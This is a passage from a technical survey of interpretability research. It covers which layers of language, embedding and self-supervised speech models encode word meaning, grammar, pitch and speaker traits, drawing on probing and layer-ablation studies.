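According to Skean and colleagues, the middle layers are often the most informative because they compress the text, discarding noise and keeping what matters for many tasks. The final layers then specialise in the pretraining objective. For example, after *I have been waiting three weeks for my*, a decoder's last hidden state has to favour words such as *refund* or *parcel*, while a classifier needs information that identifies the text as a complaint.

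As evidence of compression, Skean and colleagues measured the matrix entropy of the tokens in a prompt. In Pythia, this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, and the drop grows during training and is greater in larger models. They attribute the drop to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each element from those before it, and they tested this idea on five image models. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, had its lowest entropy and best accuracy in the middle layers. The other four models have different training objectives, and their accuracy kept rising until the last layer.

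The division between autoregressive and other models is less clear for text. Mamba is autoregressive, but its entropy stays fairly flat, and it still gained four points from a better choice of layer. BERT is not autoregressive and compresses little, yet Skean and colleagues found better intermediate layers there too. Compression therefore can't be the general cause. Specialisation could explain why BERT's last layer, which predicts masked words, is weaker, but BEiT, an image model that reconstructs masked patches, shows no late decline.

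Low entropy may not mean that a model has discarded anything. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace the drop to the marker at the beginning of the input, whose hidden state becomes extremely large in the middle layers. They prove that such a large state lowers the entropy. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The entropy is log 100, or 4.6. If the first vector grows to length 100 and the other 99 don't change, the entropy falls to 0.1.

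Rizwan and colleagues question whether compression helps at all. In their decoders, entropy was lowest around the layers described earlier as weak at capturing sentence meaning. Scores for meaning peaked after entropy had begun to rise, in the last few layers but not always the final one. KaLM, an embedding model with bidirectional attention, had a similar weak region although its entropy stayed roughly constant.

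### Embedding models and base models

If the pretraining objective weakens the last layer, a better-suited objective should strengthen it. One test is to compare base models, which have had only pretraining, with embedding models, which receive extra training that moves the final vectors of similar texts closer together.

Comparisons of embedding models give this idea partial support. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) tested models that embed both images and text, taking the token vectors from different layers. For jina-embeddings-v4, the final layer scored more than 2.5 points higher than any intermediate layer. Two Qwen3-VL-Embedding models scored highest before the final layer, at layer 20 of 28 and layer 28 of 36, but the smaller model's best layer beat its final layer by only 0.06 points.

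*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) tested the text-generation models Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. Intermediate layers beat the final one in every model, and a fixed depth of 60% worked well. But the vectors came from a normalisation step inside the block, so some of the gain may come from that choice rather than from depth.

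Jiang and colleagues measured where a layer's main directions change course most sharply. The average relative depth was 0.56 in 13 encoder embedding models, 0.78 in six base decoders and 0.89 in 12 decoder embedding models. Training a decoder to produce embeddings may move this change closer to the output, where the new objective applies. The groups contain different models, though, so comparing the same decoders before and after this training would give better evidence.

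The best layer also depends on how researchers combine the token vectors. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, compared 25 mostly small models on 13 datasets. When they averaged the vectors of all tokens, the best layer was in the first third of the model in 61.1% of runs. When they used only the vector of CLS, a marker at the start of the text, the best layer came late in 66.8% of runs. Averaging includes every token at any layer, so it doesn't depend on attention having already brought information from the other tokens into the CLS vector.

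Always picking the best layer, with knowledge of all the test scores, would have improved on the last layer by a modest 3.0 points in encoders and 1.6 points in four decoders that answered multiple-choice questions. Batra and colleagues recovered about 40% of the gain in encoders without labels. Their method favours layers where different texts spread out in many directions. This need not contradict the compression account, because the tokens within each text can bunch together while the texts stay far apart.

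Two further results for decoders point to the upper half of the stack. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) built embeddings from different bands of layers in Llama 2 and tested them on 14 tasks. Layers between 50% and 85% of the depth averaged 51.8, while those between 20% and 50% averaged 42.1. *ReverseEOL* (2026) used prompts such as one that asks for the meaning of a sentence in a single word, and found that the second-to-last layer was usually the best or close to it. Such a prompt makes the next token depend on the meaning of the whole sentence, so specialising in next-token prediction does less harm.

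### Deleting and swapping layers

Task scores show what has accumulated by a given layer, but not what each block contributes. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) studied this in eight GPT-2 and Pythia decoders by either deleting a block, so that the hidden state passed unchanged to the next one, or swapping two neighbouring blocks. Deleting or swapping the first block ruined the predictions, and in Pythia models swapping the last two blocks was similarly harmful. The models were far less sensitive to changes in the middle blocks, where they kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy and swapping two blocks did less damage than deleting one.

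Middle layers can be informative despite this robustness. A probe at layer 12 reads the sum of everything the first 12 blocks have added, while deleting one block removes only that block's addition.

Lad and colleagues propose that decoders work in four overlapping stages. In the first, detokenisation, the model assembles tokens into words and names. Consistent with this, attention to the five preceding tokens is strongest in the early layers. In Pythia 2.8B, one early attention head carries information from the first tokens of a four-token word to its last. Deleting the first block also damages the model, but this is weaker evidence, because whatever the block's function, deleting it gives the later blocks input unlike anything in their training.

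*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) provides more direct evidence from twelve models. It used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another, and found that detokenisation happens mostly in the first 6–30% of layers. In layer 1, attention brings a weak signal from the preceding token to the last piece of the word, and the feed-forward step combines the two. How deep the process goes depends on how a model encodes token positions, not on its size.

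The second stage, feature engineering, lasts until about the midpoint. Lad and colleagues' evidence for this stage comes largely from earlier studies, in which probes for places and dates improved steadily across these layers and interventions on sentiment or truth had their greatest effect there. Their own logit-lens readings moved little towards the final prediction at this stage. Since the lens is unreliable in early layers, this shows only that a prediction is not yet represented in the last layer's coordinates.

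In the third stage, prediction ensembling, many neurons jointly turn these features into a prediction. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the model's output matrix shows which tokens it promotes. "Prediction neurons", which strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, appear around the midpoint and are most common at a relative depth of about 0.85. To test whether they work together, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would end in *-ing*. Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on any single neuron. This is consistent with an ensemble but is weak evidence for one, because probes usually improve with more inputs.

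The last stage is residual sharpening. "Suppression neurons", which strongly lower the scores of a few tokens, outnumber prediction neurons in the final layers, and the feed-forward steps make their largest additions there. Lad and colleagues suggest that these neurons remove features that are no longer needed, which would explain why the last layer is less useful for other tasks. Despite the stage's name, predictions in some Pythia models become less certain near the end.

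### How much do later layers build on earlier ones?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether each layer uses the results of those before it. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 blocks, and ten school maths problems. They skipped one layer and measured how much this changed what each later layer ℓ added to the hidden state:

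$$\frac{\lVert \Delta^{\ell}-\bar{\Delta}^{\ell}\rVert}{\lVert \Delta^{\ell}\rVert}.$$

Here $\Delta^{\ell}$ is the layer's normal addition and $\bar{\Delta}^{\ell}$ is its addition in the run with the skipped layer.

Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half had a much weaker effect. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change over all tokens and problems, so averaging cannot have hidden a few strong effects. The late layers still mattered for predicting the next token, but when they skipped a late layer only at earlier tokens, the computations at later tokens barely changed, except for a few layers at the top. Most late layers therefore seem to adjust the current prediction independently of one another, without producing intermediate results that the model reuses.

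Csordás and colleagues found that the average depth of the layers that influenced later tokens stayed about the same as maths problems got harder and as questions required more steps. Smaller transformers that they trained only on maths did use more depth for later steps, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't explain the result.

They also compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 blocks, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's hidden state from the smaller one's. The best matches were at equal relative depth, which would pair layer 14 of the smaller model with layer 24 of the larger. The larger model therefore seems to spread similar work over more steps. If it had used its 20 extra blocks for new operations at the end, its first 28 layers should have matched the smaller model's and the rest should have been hard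 to predict.

This supports comparing models by relative depth, at least within one family. The comparison may not hold between families or between models trained differently, as the gap between 0.56 and 0.89 in Jiang's measurements suggests.

### Early guesses and later corrections

Gupta and colleagues call their account "guess-then-refine". In the early layers, the tuned lens mostly gives very frequent words, and later layers replace most of them. To check whether the lens itself caused this, they trained new lenses in which the most frequent token had a thousandth of its usual influence on training. That token still dominated the early readings, so overexposure to frequent words during the lens's training is unlikely to be the cause. However, this doesn't answer the earlier objection that the model may not have made any prediction yet.

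In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 blocks, the final prediction first reached the top rank around layer 5 for determiners such as *the*, and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Some of this difference is automatic. If the lens outputs *the* at layer 1 for most texts, it will match the final prediction at layer 1 whenever that prediction is *the*.

Facts with multi-token answers mostly avoid this problem, because names are rarely default guesses. For correct three-token answers, such as *New York City*, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once *New York* is part of the text, *City* is easy to predict.

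Gupta and colleagues measured when the final answer becomes readable and concluded that models use more depth for harder predictions. Csordás and colleagues measured which layers affect later computations and found that models don't use deeper layers for harder maths problems. Both findings can be true because an answer can become readable before the model has finished computing. *City*, for example, can be readable at layer 12 even though the remaining 20 blocks still run and adjust its probability.

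### Which layers are "the middle"?

The intervention studies all find a change about halfway through a decoder. Prediction neurons appear there, and later layers stop depending strongly on one another. Gupta and colleagues found that, in multiple-choice questions, the valid options had usually reached the top ranks by that point, and the second half of the model selected between them. However, researchers describe layers across a much wider range as informative.

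| What the study located | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of tokens into words | 0.06–0.30 | *Inside the LLM Word Factory* |
| Most frequent position of the best layer when averaging all tokens | First third | Batra and colleagues |
| Weak sentence meaning in decoders | 0.4–0.6 | Rizwan and colleagues |
| Drop in influence on later layers | About 0.5 | Csordás and colleagues |
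| Good fixed depth for classification | 0.6 | *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* |
| Best band of layers for embeddings from Llama 2 | 0.5–0.85 | *LLM-based Embeddings* |
| Highest share of prediction neurons | About 0.85 | Lad and colleagues |
| Usual best layer with prompts for embeddings | Second-to-last layer | *ReverseEOL* |

In several decoder studies, the best "intermediate" layers lie in the upper half, where the model is already forming its prediction. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the specialisation account, in which the model finishes building general features at the midpoint and then overwrites them. The model may start forming its prediction without losing much other information, and the decline may come only near the output, where suppression neurons are most common. Switching off those neurons and scoring the last layers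 again would test this.

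## Where do sounds, words and grammar appear in speech models?

A speech encoder has to identify words from a sequence of 20-millisecond frames, whereas a text model receives them as input. Pasad and colleagues traced this process through the layers of wav2vec 2.0 in a 2021 analysis on which much later work builds. The hidden states in the first layers resemble a spectrogram. Further up, phones become clearest first, followed by the identity of words and then their meaning. Towards the output this order reverses, and the hidden states become more like the input again.

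### From sound to words and back

In the 12-layer model, the peaks were close together. Phones were clearest around layers 6 and 7, and word meaning, measured by similarity to GloVe vectors, peaked at layers 7 and 8. The order is easier to see in the 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours of audio. There, word meaning peaked at layers 14 to 16, the same relative depth as in the smaller model, and word identity stayed high from layer 12 to layer 18. Phones peaked at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19, with a dip in the layers where words were clearest.

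The larger model may therefore drop some detail about single sounds while it assembles words, and restore it later. But Pasad and colleagues averaged only the frames inside each phone, so they may have missed information that attention had spread to neighbouring frames. A 24-layer model trained on just 960 hours had no dip, which suggests that the extra training data, not the extra layers, caused it.

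The last layers return towards the input because of how wav2vec 2.0 learns. For each masked frame, the output has to match the true layer-0 vector more closely than it matches the distractors, so the last layers have to produce something like a local piece of sound. Context only helps the model produce it. *Wave to Syntax* (Shen, Alishahi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the singular noun *book* comes between a plural subject and the verb *are*. If the mask covers *are*, a model can reconstruct it better by keeping track of the plural subject. Once the model has identified *are*, however, it needs the sound of that word and no longer the number of the subject.

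In a later comparison of eleven models, Pasad and colleagues found that hidden states hardly changed from layer to layer in a network with random weights. Training must therefore cause the hidden states to become less similar to the input and then more similar again in later layers.

The last two layers of wav2vec 2.0 often break the trend of the earlier layers. When Pasad and colleagues masked parts of the input, as in pretraining, and examined only the masked frames, the trend continued through those two layers, and phones and words became easier to identify from them. Most analyses use unmasked speech, although pretraining scores the model only on masked frames. A sudden drop in the final layers may therefore partly result from testing on unmasked speech.

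### What recognition training changes

Fine-tuning for speech recognition adds a new output layer and trains the model to predict letters, so nothing in the training makes the last layers resemble the sound again. Pasad and colleagues found that after this training, the deep layers continued to diverge from the input, and the top layers changed most. In the 24-layer model, word identity became clearer in layers 19 to 24. Phones did not always become clearer, and word meaning gained much less, presumably because speech recognition requires identifying words but not understanding them.

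If fine-tuning has to undo what the top layers learned, resetting them first might work better. Pasad and colleagues tested this on the 12-layer model by giving its top layers new random weights before fine-tuning. The table compares the word error rate (WER) after standard fine-tuning with the WER after this reset.

| Transcribed speech for fine-tuning | Layers reset | WER, clean recordings | WER, harder recordings |
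|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 49.0% → 44.1% | 56.7% → 51.8% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 20.3% → 19.8% | 29.8% → 29.3% |
| 10 hours | 1 | 11.3% → 10.9% | 20.6% → 19.4% |

The gain is large only with ten minutes of speech, probably because fine-tuning on more data can correct the top layers without replacing them. The curves suggested that the top layers were a poor starting point for recognition. The experiment is stronger evidence of this than the curves alone, because replacing those layers lowered the error rate.

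### Why HuBERT peaks later

In the comparison of eleven models, information about phones and words peaked in intermediate layers for wav2vec 2.0 and its relatives. It peaked in higher layers for HuBERT and WavLM, whose representations also returned less clearly towards the input. Differences in pretraining losses and targets could explain this. The targets of wav2vec 2.0 come from layer 0, whereas HuBERT's final version predicts labels from an intermediate layer of an earlier model.

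Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, separated the two. Both losses have the form

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(x,e_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp(\text{sim}(x,e_{c'})/\tau)},$$

where *x* is the model's output for a masked frame, $e_c$ is the vector for the correct label, sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant. In HuBERT, the set *C* contains every label. In wav2vec 2.0, it contains the correct one and a sample of labels from other masked frames in the same recording. Replacing one set with the other therefore changes the loss and leaves the rest of HuBERT as it was.

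HuBERT's training targets change between rounds. In the first round, the model predicts clusters of simple acoustic features. Researchers then cluster the hidden states at layer 6 of the trained model and train a new model from scratch to predict those clusters. Huo and Dunbar trained models for both rounds with each loss. After the first round, the correlation with word identity peaked at about 0.6 in layers 6 and 7 and fell almost to its starting value by the end, as in wav2vec 2.0. After the second round, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell far less. Changing the loss made no comparable difference. Longer training doesn't explain the change between rounds, because a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many updates as both rounds together still looked like a first-round model.

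Two further experiments are consistent with this. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on HuBERT after 250,000 updates in each training round. The best layer for phonemes was layer 5 in the first round and layer 9 in the second, with both linear and MLP probes. Clark and colleagues studied a variant of HuBERT with an additional loss in the middle of the network. This loss produced a second peak of word information there and lowered the word error rate from 6.35% to 5.85%. Processing the speech in longer time steps had no such effect, although the variant's designers had expected it to bring out more abstract units.

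The last layers of a speech model thus seem to move towards whatever its targets contain. De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch and measured nine levels of structure, from acoustics to syntax. In second-round HuBERT, the shift towards the targets even changed the order of the peaks, so that meaning and grammar peaked before phones, syllables and word forms. These last three stayed easy to read up to the output. The model still returns from abstract to more concrete properties, but only as far as phones and word forms, not to the sound itself.

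### Grammar at the level of the word

In the wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT models trained on Dutch, information about acoustic features, phones and syllables peaked at progressively higher layers. Most measures of words and grammar then peaked together at layer 7 of 12. Pasad and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their study of English words, where pronunciation peaked in lower layers than parts of speech and classes of meaning, which peaked in the same layers in the 12-layer models. They suggest that a speech model uses most of its layers to infer sounds, so it has fewer layers than BERT over which to spread finer distinctions.

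A model can get a high syntax score without having learned any words. De Heer Kloots and colleagues tested a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of environmental sound without speech. At layer 6, first-round HuBERT did no better than this model on parts of speech or dependency trees. Some of what the probes detect must therefore be available from general acoustic patterns, perhaps word length or the pauses between words. Yet second-round HuBERT, which learned to predict clusters from layer 6 of the first-round model, reached higher peaks than that model on both measures.

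Comparing a model with the baseline during training also shows when it begins to learn grammar. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained on Dutch overtook the baseline on most measures after about 10,000 updates, but needed around 25,000 for parts of speech and 50,000 for dependencies. This could mean the model has to recognise words before it can learn how they combine. De Heer Kloots and colleagues note that testing this would require suppressing word forms during training and checking whether syntax still develops.

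Shen and colleagues asked how much of the grammatical information in speech models goes beyond the choice of words. Their probe used the average of a recording's frames to predict the depth of the sentence's phrase-structure tree, which is greater when phrases are nested inside one another. They compared the results with a bag of words, which lists the words in the sentence without their order. This is a strong baseline because words like *which* or *because* often signal a subordinate clause. The speech models did best in the middle to deep layers, where they outperformed the bag of words once the probe also received the number of words. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the syntactic information is tied to particular words.

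In the last layers of the pretrained models, the score fell back to its first-layer level. The fall was smaller after fine-tuning for recognition. It was absent in a model trained only to match spoken captions with images, which again suggests that the training objective causes the fall.

### Minimal pairs in sixteen models

Minimal pairs can test grammar while keeping most of the words the same. *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a synthetic voice to turn 116,300 written pairs into speech. The pairs cover 67 grammatical tasks and 4 conceptual ones. At each layer of 16 models, a linear probe classified sentences as acceptable or unacceptable from the average of all frames. The last column shows the approximate accuracy of the self-supervised models at their best layers.

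| Level | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | *Mark figured out that most governments appreciate Steve* | *Mark figured out who most governments appreciate Steve* | Over 90% |
| Syntax and meaning | *Even Suzanne has really joked around* | *Even Suzanne has ever joked around* | Over 90% |
| Word forms | *The hospital appreciates Claire* | *The hospitals appreciates Claire* | 80–90% |
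| Concepts | *A kettle is used for boiling* | *A hammer is used for boiling* | About 60% |

Across all models, probes were about 20 percentage points more accurate on syntax than on concepts, even counting the syntax pairs that also involve meaning. He et al. take this as evidence that speech models encode form better than meaning. Probes could detect syntax from the lower-middle layers on, but they detected word forms, such as the plural in *hospitals*, only from much later layers.

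Some of these differences may come from the pairs themselves. In the first example, the acceptable sentence contains *that* and the unacceptable one contains *who*. If the other pairs in the task follow the same template, a probe can succeed by detecting *who*, without any information about sentence structure. A probe could use *ever* in the same way in the second example. The agreement and conceptual pairs are harder to solve this way, because *hospitals* is correct before *appreciate* and a hammer is the right answer to other questions. This could explain both the lower scores on those tasks and the late appearance of word forms.

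Models with random weights also beat chance on many of the syntax tasks, as one would expect if simple acoustic differences helped. He and colleagues correct for this with a selection score,

$$\text{Selec}=\text{Acc}_{\text{trained}}\left(1+\frac{0.5-\text{Acc}_{\text{untrained}}}{0.5}\right).$$

In an invented example, a trained model scores 92% on syntax and 62% on concepts, while an untrained one scores 65% and 50%. Correcting for the untrained baseline gives selection scores of 0.64 and 0.62, which nearly removes the 30-point gap. The correction is severe, but the example shows how much the comparison depends on the baseline.

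This problem has less effect on the shape of the curves across layers, because every layer is tested on the same sentences. In wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, accuracy peaked in the middle or upper-middle layers and dropped sharply in the last few. In recognition encoders and in the audio encoders of large language models such as Qwen-Audio, accuracy levelled off or kept rising. By the selection score, however, some recognition encoders also declined in late layers, while Whisper and Qwen-Audio kept rising, so the contrast with the first three models is best supported for these two.

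He and colleagues also tested single frames at different times before and after the critical word, the one that differs between the two sentences. In the self-supervised models, syntax was easiest to read from frames 500 to 600 milliseconds before this word began. These models are encoders, so a frame at that point can already draw on the critical word through attention, and the early peak does not mean that they predict the error. The result shows that they store information about a word well outside the word's own frames, which an analysis restricted to those frames would miss. In Whisper and Qwen-Audio, accuracy rose more gradually and peaked around the start of the word or shortly after it.

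### Meaning, or words that sound alike?

Words that are related in meaning often share sounds, as *teach* and *teacher* do, so a model could appear to encode meaning when it only encodes pronunciation. To check for this in wav2vec 2.0, Pasad and colleagues compared the model's similarity scores for pairs of words with human judgements of how similar their meanings are. The best layer's scores matched the human judgements less closely than GloVe's did, but more closely than measures based on spelling or pronunciation, which suggests that the model learns something about meaning.

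In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) compared near-homophones such as *dog* and *dig* with synonyms such as *dog* and *puppy*, using the cosine similarity of their averaged frames. In every layer of all six models, near-homophones were more similar than synonyms. Synonyms were still more similar than random pairs. Unlike in BERT, the same layers were best for both sound and meaning.

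The main comparisons used words cut out of their recordings, so the models had no context. But in HuBERT-Large the order was the same when the model was given the whole sentence. Huo and Dunbar raise a more serious objection, warning that irrelevant dimensions can make cosine similarity miss information. Choi and colleagues thus show that sound dominates the distances between words, but a probe might still recover meaning accurately.

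Huo and Dunbar's own experiment, in which they removed short sequences of phonemes, had more favourable results. Before the removal, a linear probe identified words with slightly more than 90% accuracy at its best layers (7 and 8 in wav2vec 2.0, 9 and 10 in HuBERT). After the removal, the probe was still far better than guessing at these layers, even for words of six phonemes, though it may have relied on sound patterns longer than the sequences removed.

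Practical tests of understanding can be just as ambiguous. In the Fluent Speech Commands data set, a system has to identify what a speaker wants, such as changing the language or fetching a newspaper. Frozen speech models score over 99%, but the task only requires them to recognise words, not to relate their meanings. Choi and colleagues showed this by giving a decision tree only the word counts of each command. It scored 100%, even on speakers it had not encountered in training.

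Similarity between whole sentences is a better test, because paraphrases can use different words. Pasad and colleagues compared speech models with human similarity ratings for 638 pairs of spoken sentences. The share of words two sentences had in common correlated with the ratings at 0.4. The best layers of the speech models reached at least 0.6, and a text model given the written sentences reached 0.77. The speech models thus capture more than exact repetition of words. However, some of their advantage may come from related forms such as *cook* and *cooking*, which sound alike but do not count as shared words.

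Choi and colleagues also found that English words were more similar to their translations than to random foreign words, even in a WavLM model trained only on English. They suggest that the models may have a limited ability to translate. But pairs such as *music* and Italian *musica* could produce the same effect just because they sound alike.

Homophones avoid this problem because a model cannot tell them apart by sound. De Heer Kloots and colleagues tested whether models represented a Dutch word as closer to another recording of itself than to a homophone. Their models did this better than the one trained on environmental sound. But many pairs differ only in number or tense, such as *brigade* and its plural *brigaden*, whose final *n* is silent here. As with the French *livres*, a model can distinguish them from the grammar of the sentence, so success shows that it uses context but is little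 evidence that it represents what the words mean.

### Pitch, stress and tone

Speech also carries information that spelling leaves out. Tanibata and colleagues compared two such properties, pitch and word stress, with phonemes and phoneme boundaries. They measured pitch both as a frequency and as high or low for that speaker. They trained MLP probes on every layer at many points during pretraining. They scored the frequency probes by the share of variance explained and the others by F1, which combines precision and recall.

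| Property | Best layer, wav2vec 2.0 | Best layer, HuBERT | Early score, wav2vec 2.0 | Final score, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch as a frequency | 1 | 1 | 0.82 (10,000 updates) | 0.92 |
| Pitch relative to the speaker | 5 | 7 | 0.74 (100 updates) | 0.86 |
| Phone boundaries | 1 | 4 | 0.65–0.68 (100 updates) | 0.79 |
| Word stress | 8 | 7 | 0.58 (100 updates) | 0.88 |
| Phoneme identity | 8 | 9 | 0.18 (100 updates) | 0.83 |

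Pitch as a frequency was clearest at layer 1 throughout training, while the middle layers lost some of it. Relative pitch, which requires a comparison with the rest of the speaker's range, was slightly clearer in the middle layers than elsewhere. Tanibata and colleagues conclude that a property's depth and the time at which a model learns it depend on how abstract the property is, not on whether it concerns single sounds or the melody of speech.

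For relative pitch and phone boundaries, though, knowing the best layer tells us little because the scores barely differ between layers. All twelve layers of both models scored between about 0.80 and 0.86 for relative pitch and between 0.73 and 0.79 for phone boundaries. The model also reached most of the final score after only 100 updates, when it had learned almost nothing. Stress shows a clearer pattern in wav2vec 2.0, where the score fell from 0.88 at layer 8 to 0.64 in the top two layers, much as it did for phonemes and words. But the stress data consist of 600 word recordings by ten speakers, less than five minutes in all. They come from *Prosodic ABX*, a project that measures such contrasts without training a probe.

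In tone languages, pitch distinguishes words that otherwise sound the same, so a model that discards it in its upper layers could lose information needed to identify a word. *How Far Do SSL Speech Models Listen for Tone?* (2025) reports that about 40% of the world's languages are tonal, but that most analyses of tone in speech models concern Mandarin and a few others. It found that what a model learns in fine-tuning carries over to tone recognition when the training leads it to use stretches of speech about as long as the tones. Whether a model retains pitch information through to its output may therefore depend on the language and the fine-tuning task. Layer curves for English cannot show whether models retain it for the tone languages of Southeast Asia, which few studies of speech models cover.

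## Where does information about the speaker appear?

Speakers differ in how fast they talk, how they pronounce particular sounds, and their pitch, which also distinguishes words in tone languages. A speech encoder receives all of this along with the words. To find out which layers retain information about the speaker, some researchers test whether a probe can recognise people whose voices were in its training data. Others test whether a probe can identify the age band, dialect or other group of someone whose voice was not in that data. A layer can be very useful for recognising known speakers but of little use for classifying new ones.

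### Known voices and strangers

A probe can identify a known speaker from any stable peculiarity, such as a lisp or microphone hum, but it can assign a new speaker to a group only from features that the group's members share. Suppose a layer places four training speakers at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a single coordinate. The speakers at 1 and 3 come from the north, and those at 2 and 4 from the south. If each person's recordings stay close to that person's number, a probe can identify all four speakers without error, and can therefore also predict their regions. But it can't determine the region of a fifth speaker at 2.5, who is halfway between a southern speaker and a northern one.

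Herron and colleagues found the same contrast in real models. Their probes identified over 1,000 speakers almost perfectly. Each group label had at most eight possible values, but gender was the only one the probes predicted nearly as accurately.

The widest survey of speaker properties is *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, by Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025). They trained a small MLP on the averaged frames of every layer in 11 models, using recordings of 1,327 English speakers. The table shows the best layer for five properties in seven of the models. Pitch and tempo are each classed as low, normal or high.

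| Model (number of blocks) | Speaker | Gender | Pitch | Tempo | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base (12) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| HuBERT Base (12) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| WavLM Base (12) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large (24) | 19 | 19 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| HuBERT Large (24) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 24 | 13 |
| WavLM Large (24) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| HuBERT XLarge (48) | 6 | 7 | 3 | 48 | 15 |

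Information about pitch is strongest in the first few layers, whatever the model's size. Information about tempo is strongest much deeper, perhaps because a model has to separate the sounds before it can represent how fast they follow one another. Accuracy for gender was high at every layer, so it matters little which layer was best.

Information about speaker identity usually peaks in the early layers, but several of the larger models lose some of it in the middle layers and regain it later. Chiu and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that the last layers contain only linguistic content. Other experiments found less speaker information in the deep layers of the 12-block wav2vec 2.0. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) tested versions of the model pretrained on English,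 French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. In all of them, speakers were easiest to identify around layers 2 to 4 and harder to identify in layers 5 to 9, and it made no difference whether the test language matched the pretraining language.

Differences in model size and averaging may each explain part of this disagreement. Gubian's probes used an average over a single speech sound, while Chiu's used an average over a whole recording. A deep layer could spread faint traces of the voice over many frames, and averaging over the whole recording would make them easier to detect.

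These accuracies are probably higher than the probes would achieve on new speakers. Chiu and colleagues split their data by recording rather than by speaker, so the same voice could appear in both training and validation, and the probes may have reached 99% on gender partly by memorising voices. Their comparison with networks built only to recognise speakers is more informative. Those networks identified the speaker in about 98% of recordings, but probes on them got tempo right only about 68% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% for the general speech models. A network can therefore recognise speakers very well without making other features of their speech easy for a probe to read.

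### Speaker groups by layer

Herron and colleagues designed their study around strangers. They examined WavLM in two sizes and the large wav2vec 2.0 in two versions, one pretrained on English and one on 53 languages. Their recordings are commands to a smart speaker, each a few seconds long, from two corpora that companies built to test recognisers for fairness:

| | Sonos | Fair-Speech |
|---|---|---|
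| Recordings | 170,000 | 26,500 |
| Speakers | 1,038 | 593 |
| Gender | 2 groups | 2 groups |
| Age | 5 bands | 4 bands |
| Origin | 8 dialects, two of them non-native | 7 ethnic categories |
| Other labels | – | Native-speaker status, 3 levels of socio-economic background |

The probes were the reversed-gradient ones described earlier, which discourage memorising voices. The score is macro F1, the average of the groups' F1 scores, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

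The first layers already contained information about gender, but little about most other categories. Scores for those categories rose until about layer 10 in the 24-layer models and layer 5 in the 12-layer models. In the pretrained models, they then stayed roughly level, except in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0, where they changed abruptly. WavLM-large contained the most information about speakers' groups. Its pretraining mixes in other voices, which the model has to distinguish from the main speaker. Pretraining on 53 languages made little difference.

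The rise ends close to layer 11, where Pasad and colleagues found that phones were clearest in a large wav2vec 2.0 model. A layer may have to separate sounds before an unusual pronunciation of one stands out, though this would explain the rise better for dialect than for age.

Probes could barely detect ethnicity in some models and could not detect it at all in others. They could not consistently detect socio-economic background in any model. These results reflect the labels as much as the models. One of the ethnic categories covers Asian, South Asian and Asian American speakers, who do not necessarily share a way of speaking. If the speakers in a category have no sound pattern in common, a probe cannot detect the category, however much the layer retains about each individual.

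Layer 10 may not be special, since the best layer varied by trait and model on another corpus, Mozilla's Common Voice. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports that the best layers in wav2vec 2.0 were 10 for gender, 6 for age and 11 for accent, while in HuBERT they were 12, 8 and 13. Gender scored at least 0.92 in every model. Age scored only 0.35 to 0.40 across five bands, compared with 0.20 for random guessing, so even the best layer supports only a rough estimate of age.

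### What survives training for recognition

Herron and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to transcribe speech. This made gender and age much harder to detect in the later layers, while dialect, ethnicity and native-speaker status stayed about as easy to detect as before, and native-speaker status sometimes became easier. Fine-tuning for speaker identification instead kept gender and age detectable up to the later layers and did not change how easy the other three were to detect.

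They explain this by what each task needs. They call gender and age "phonetic" because these mainly affect the sound of the voice, which helps to identify a person but not a word. They call dialect, ethnicity and native-speaker status "semantic", and say a recogniser keeps this information because it helps with transcription.

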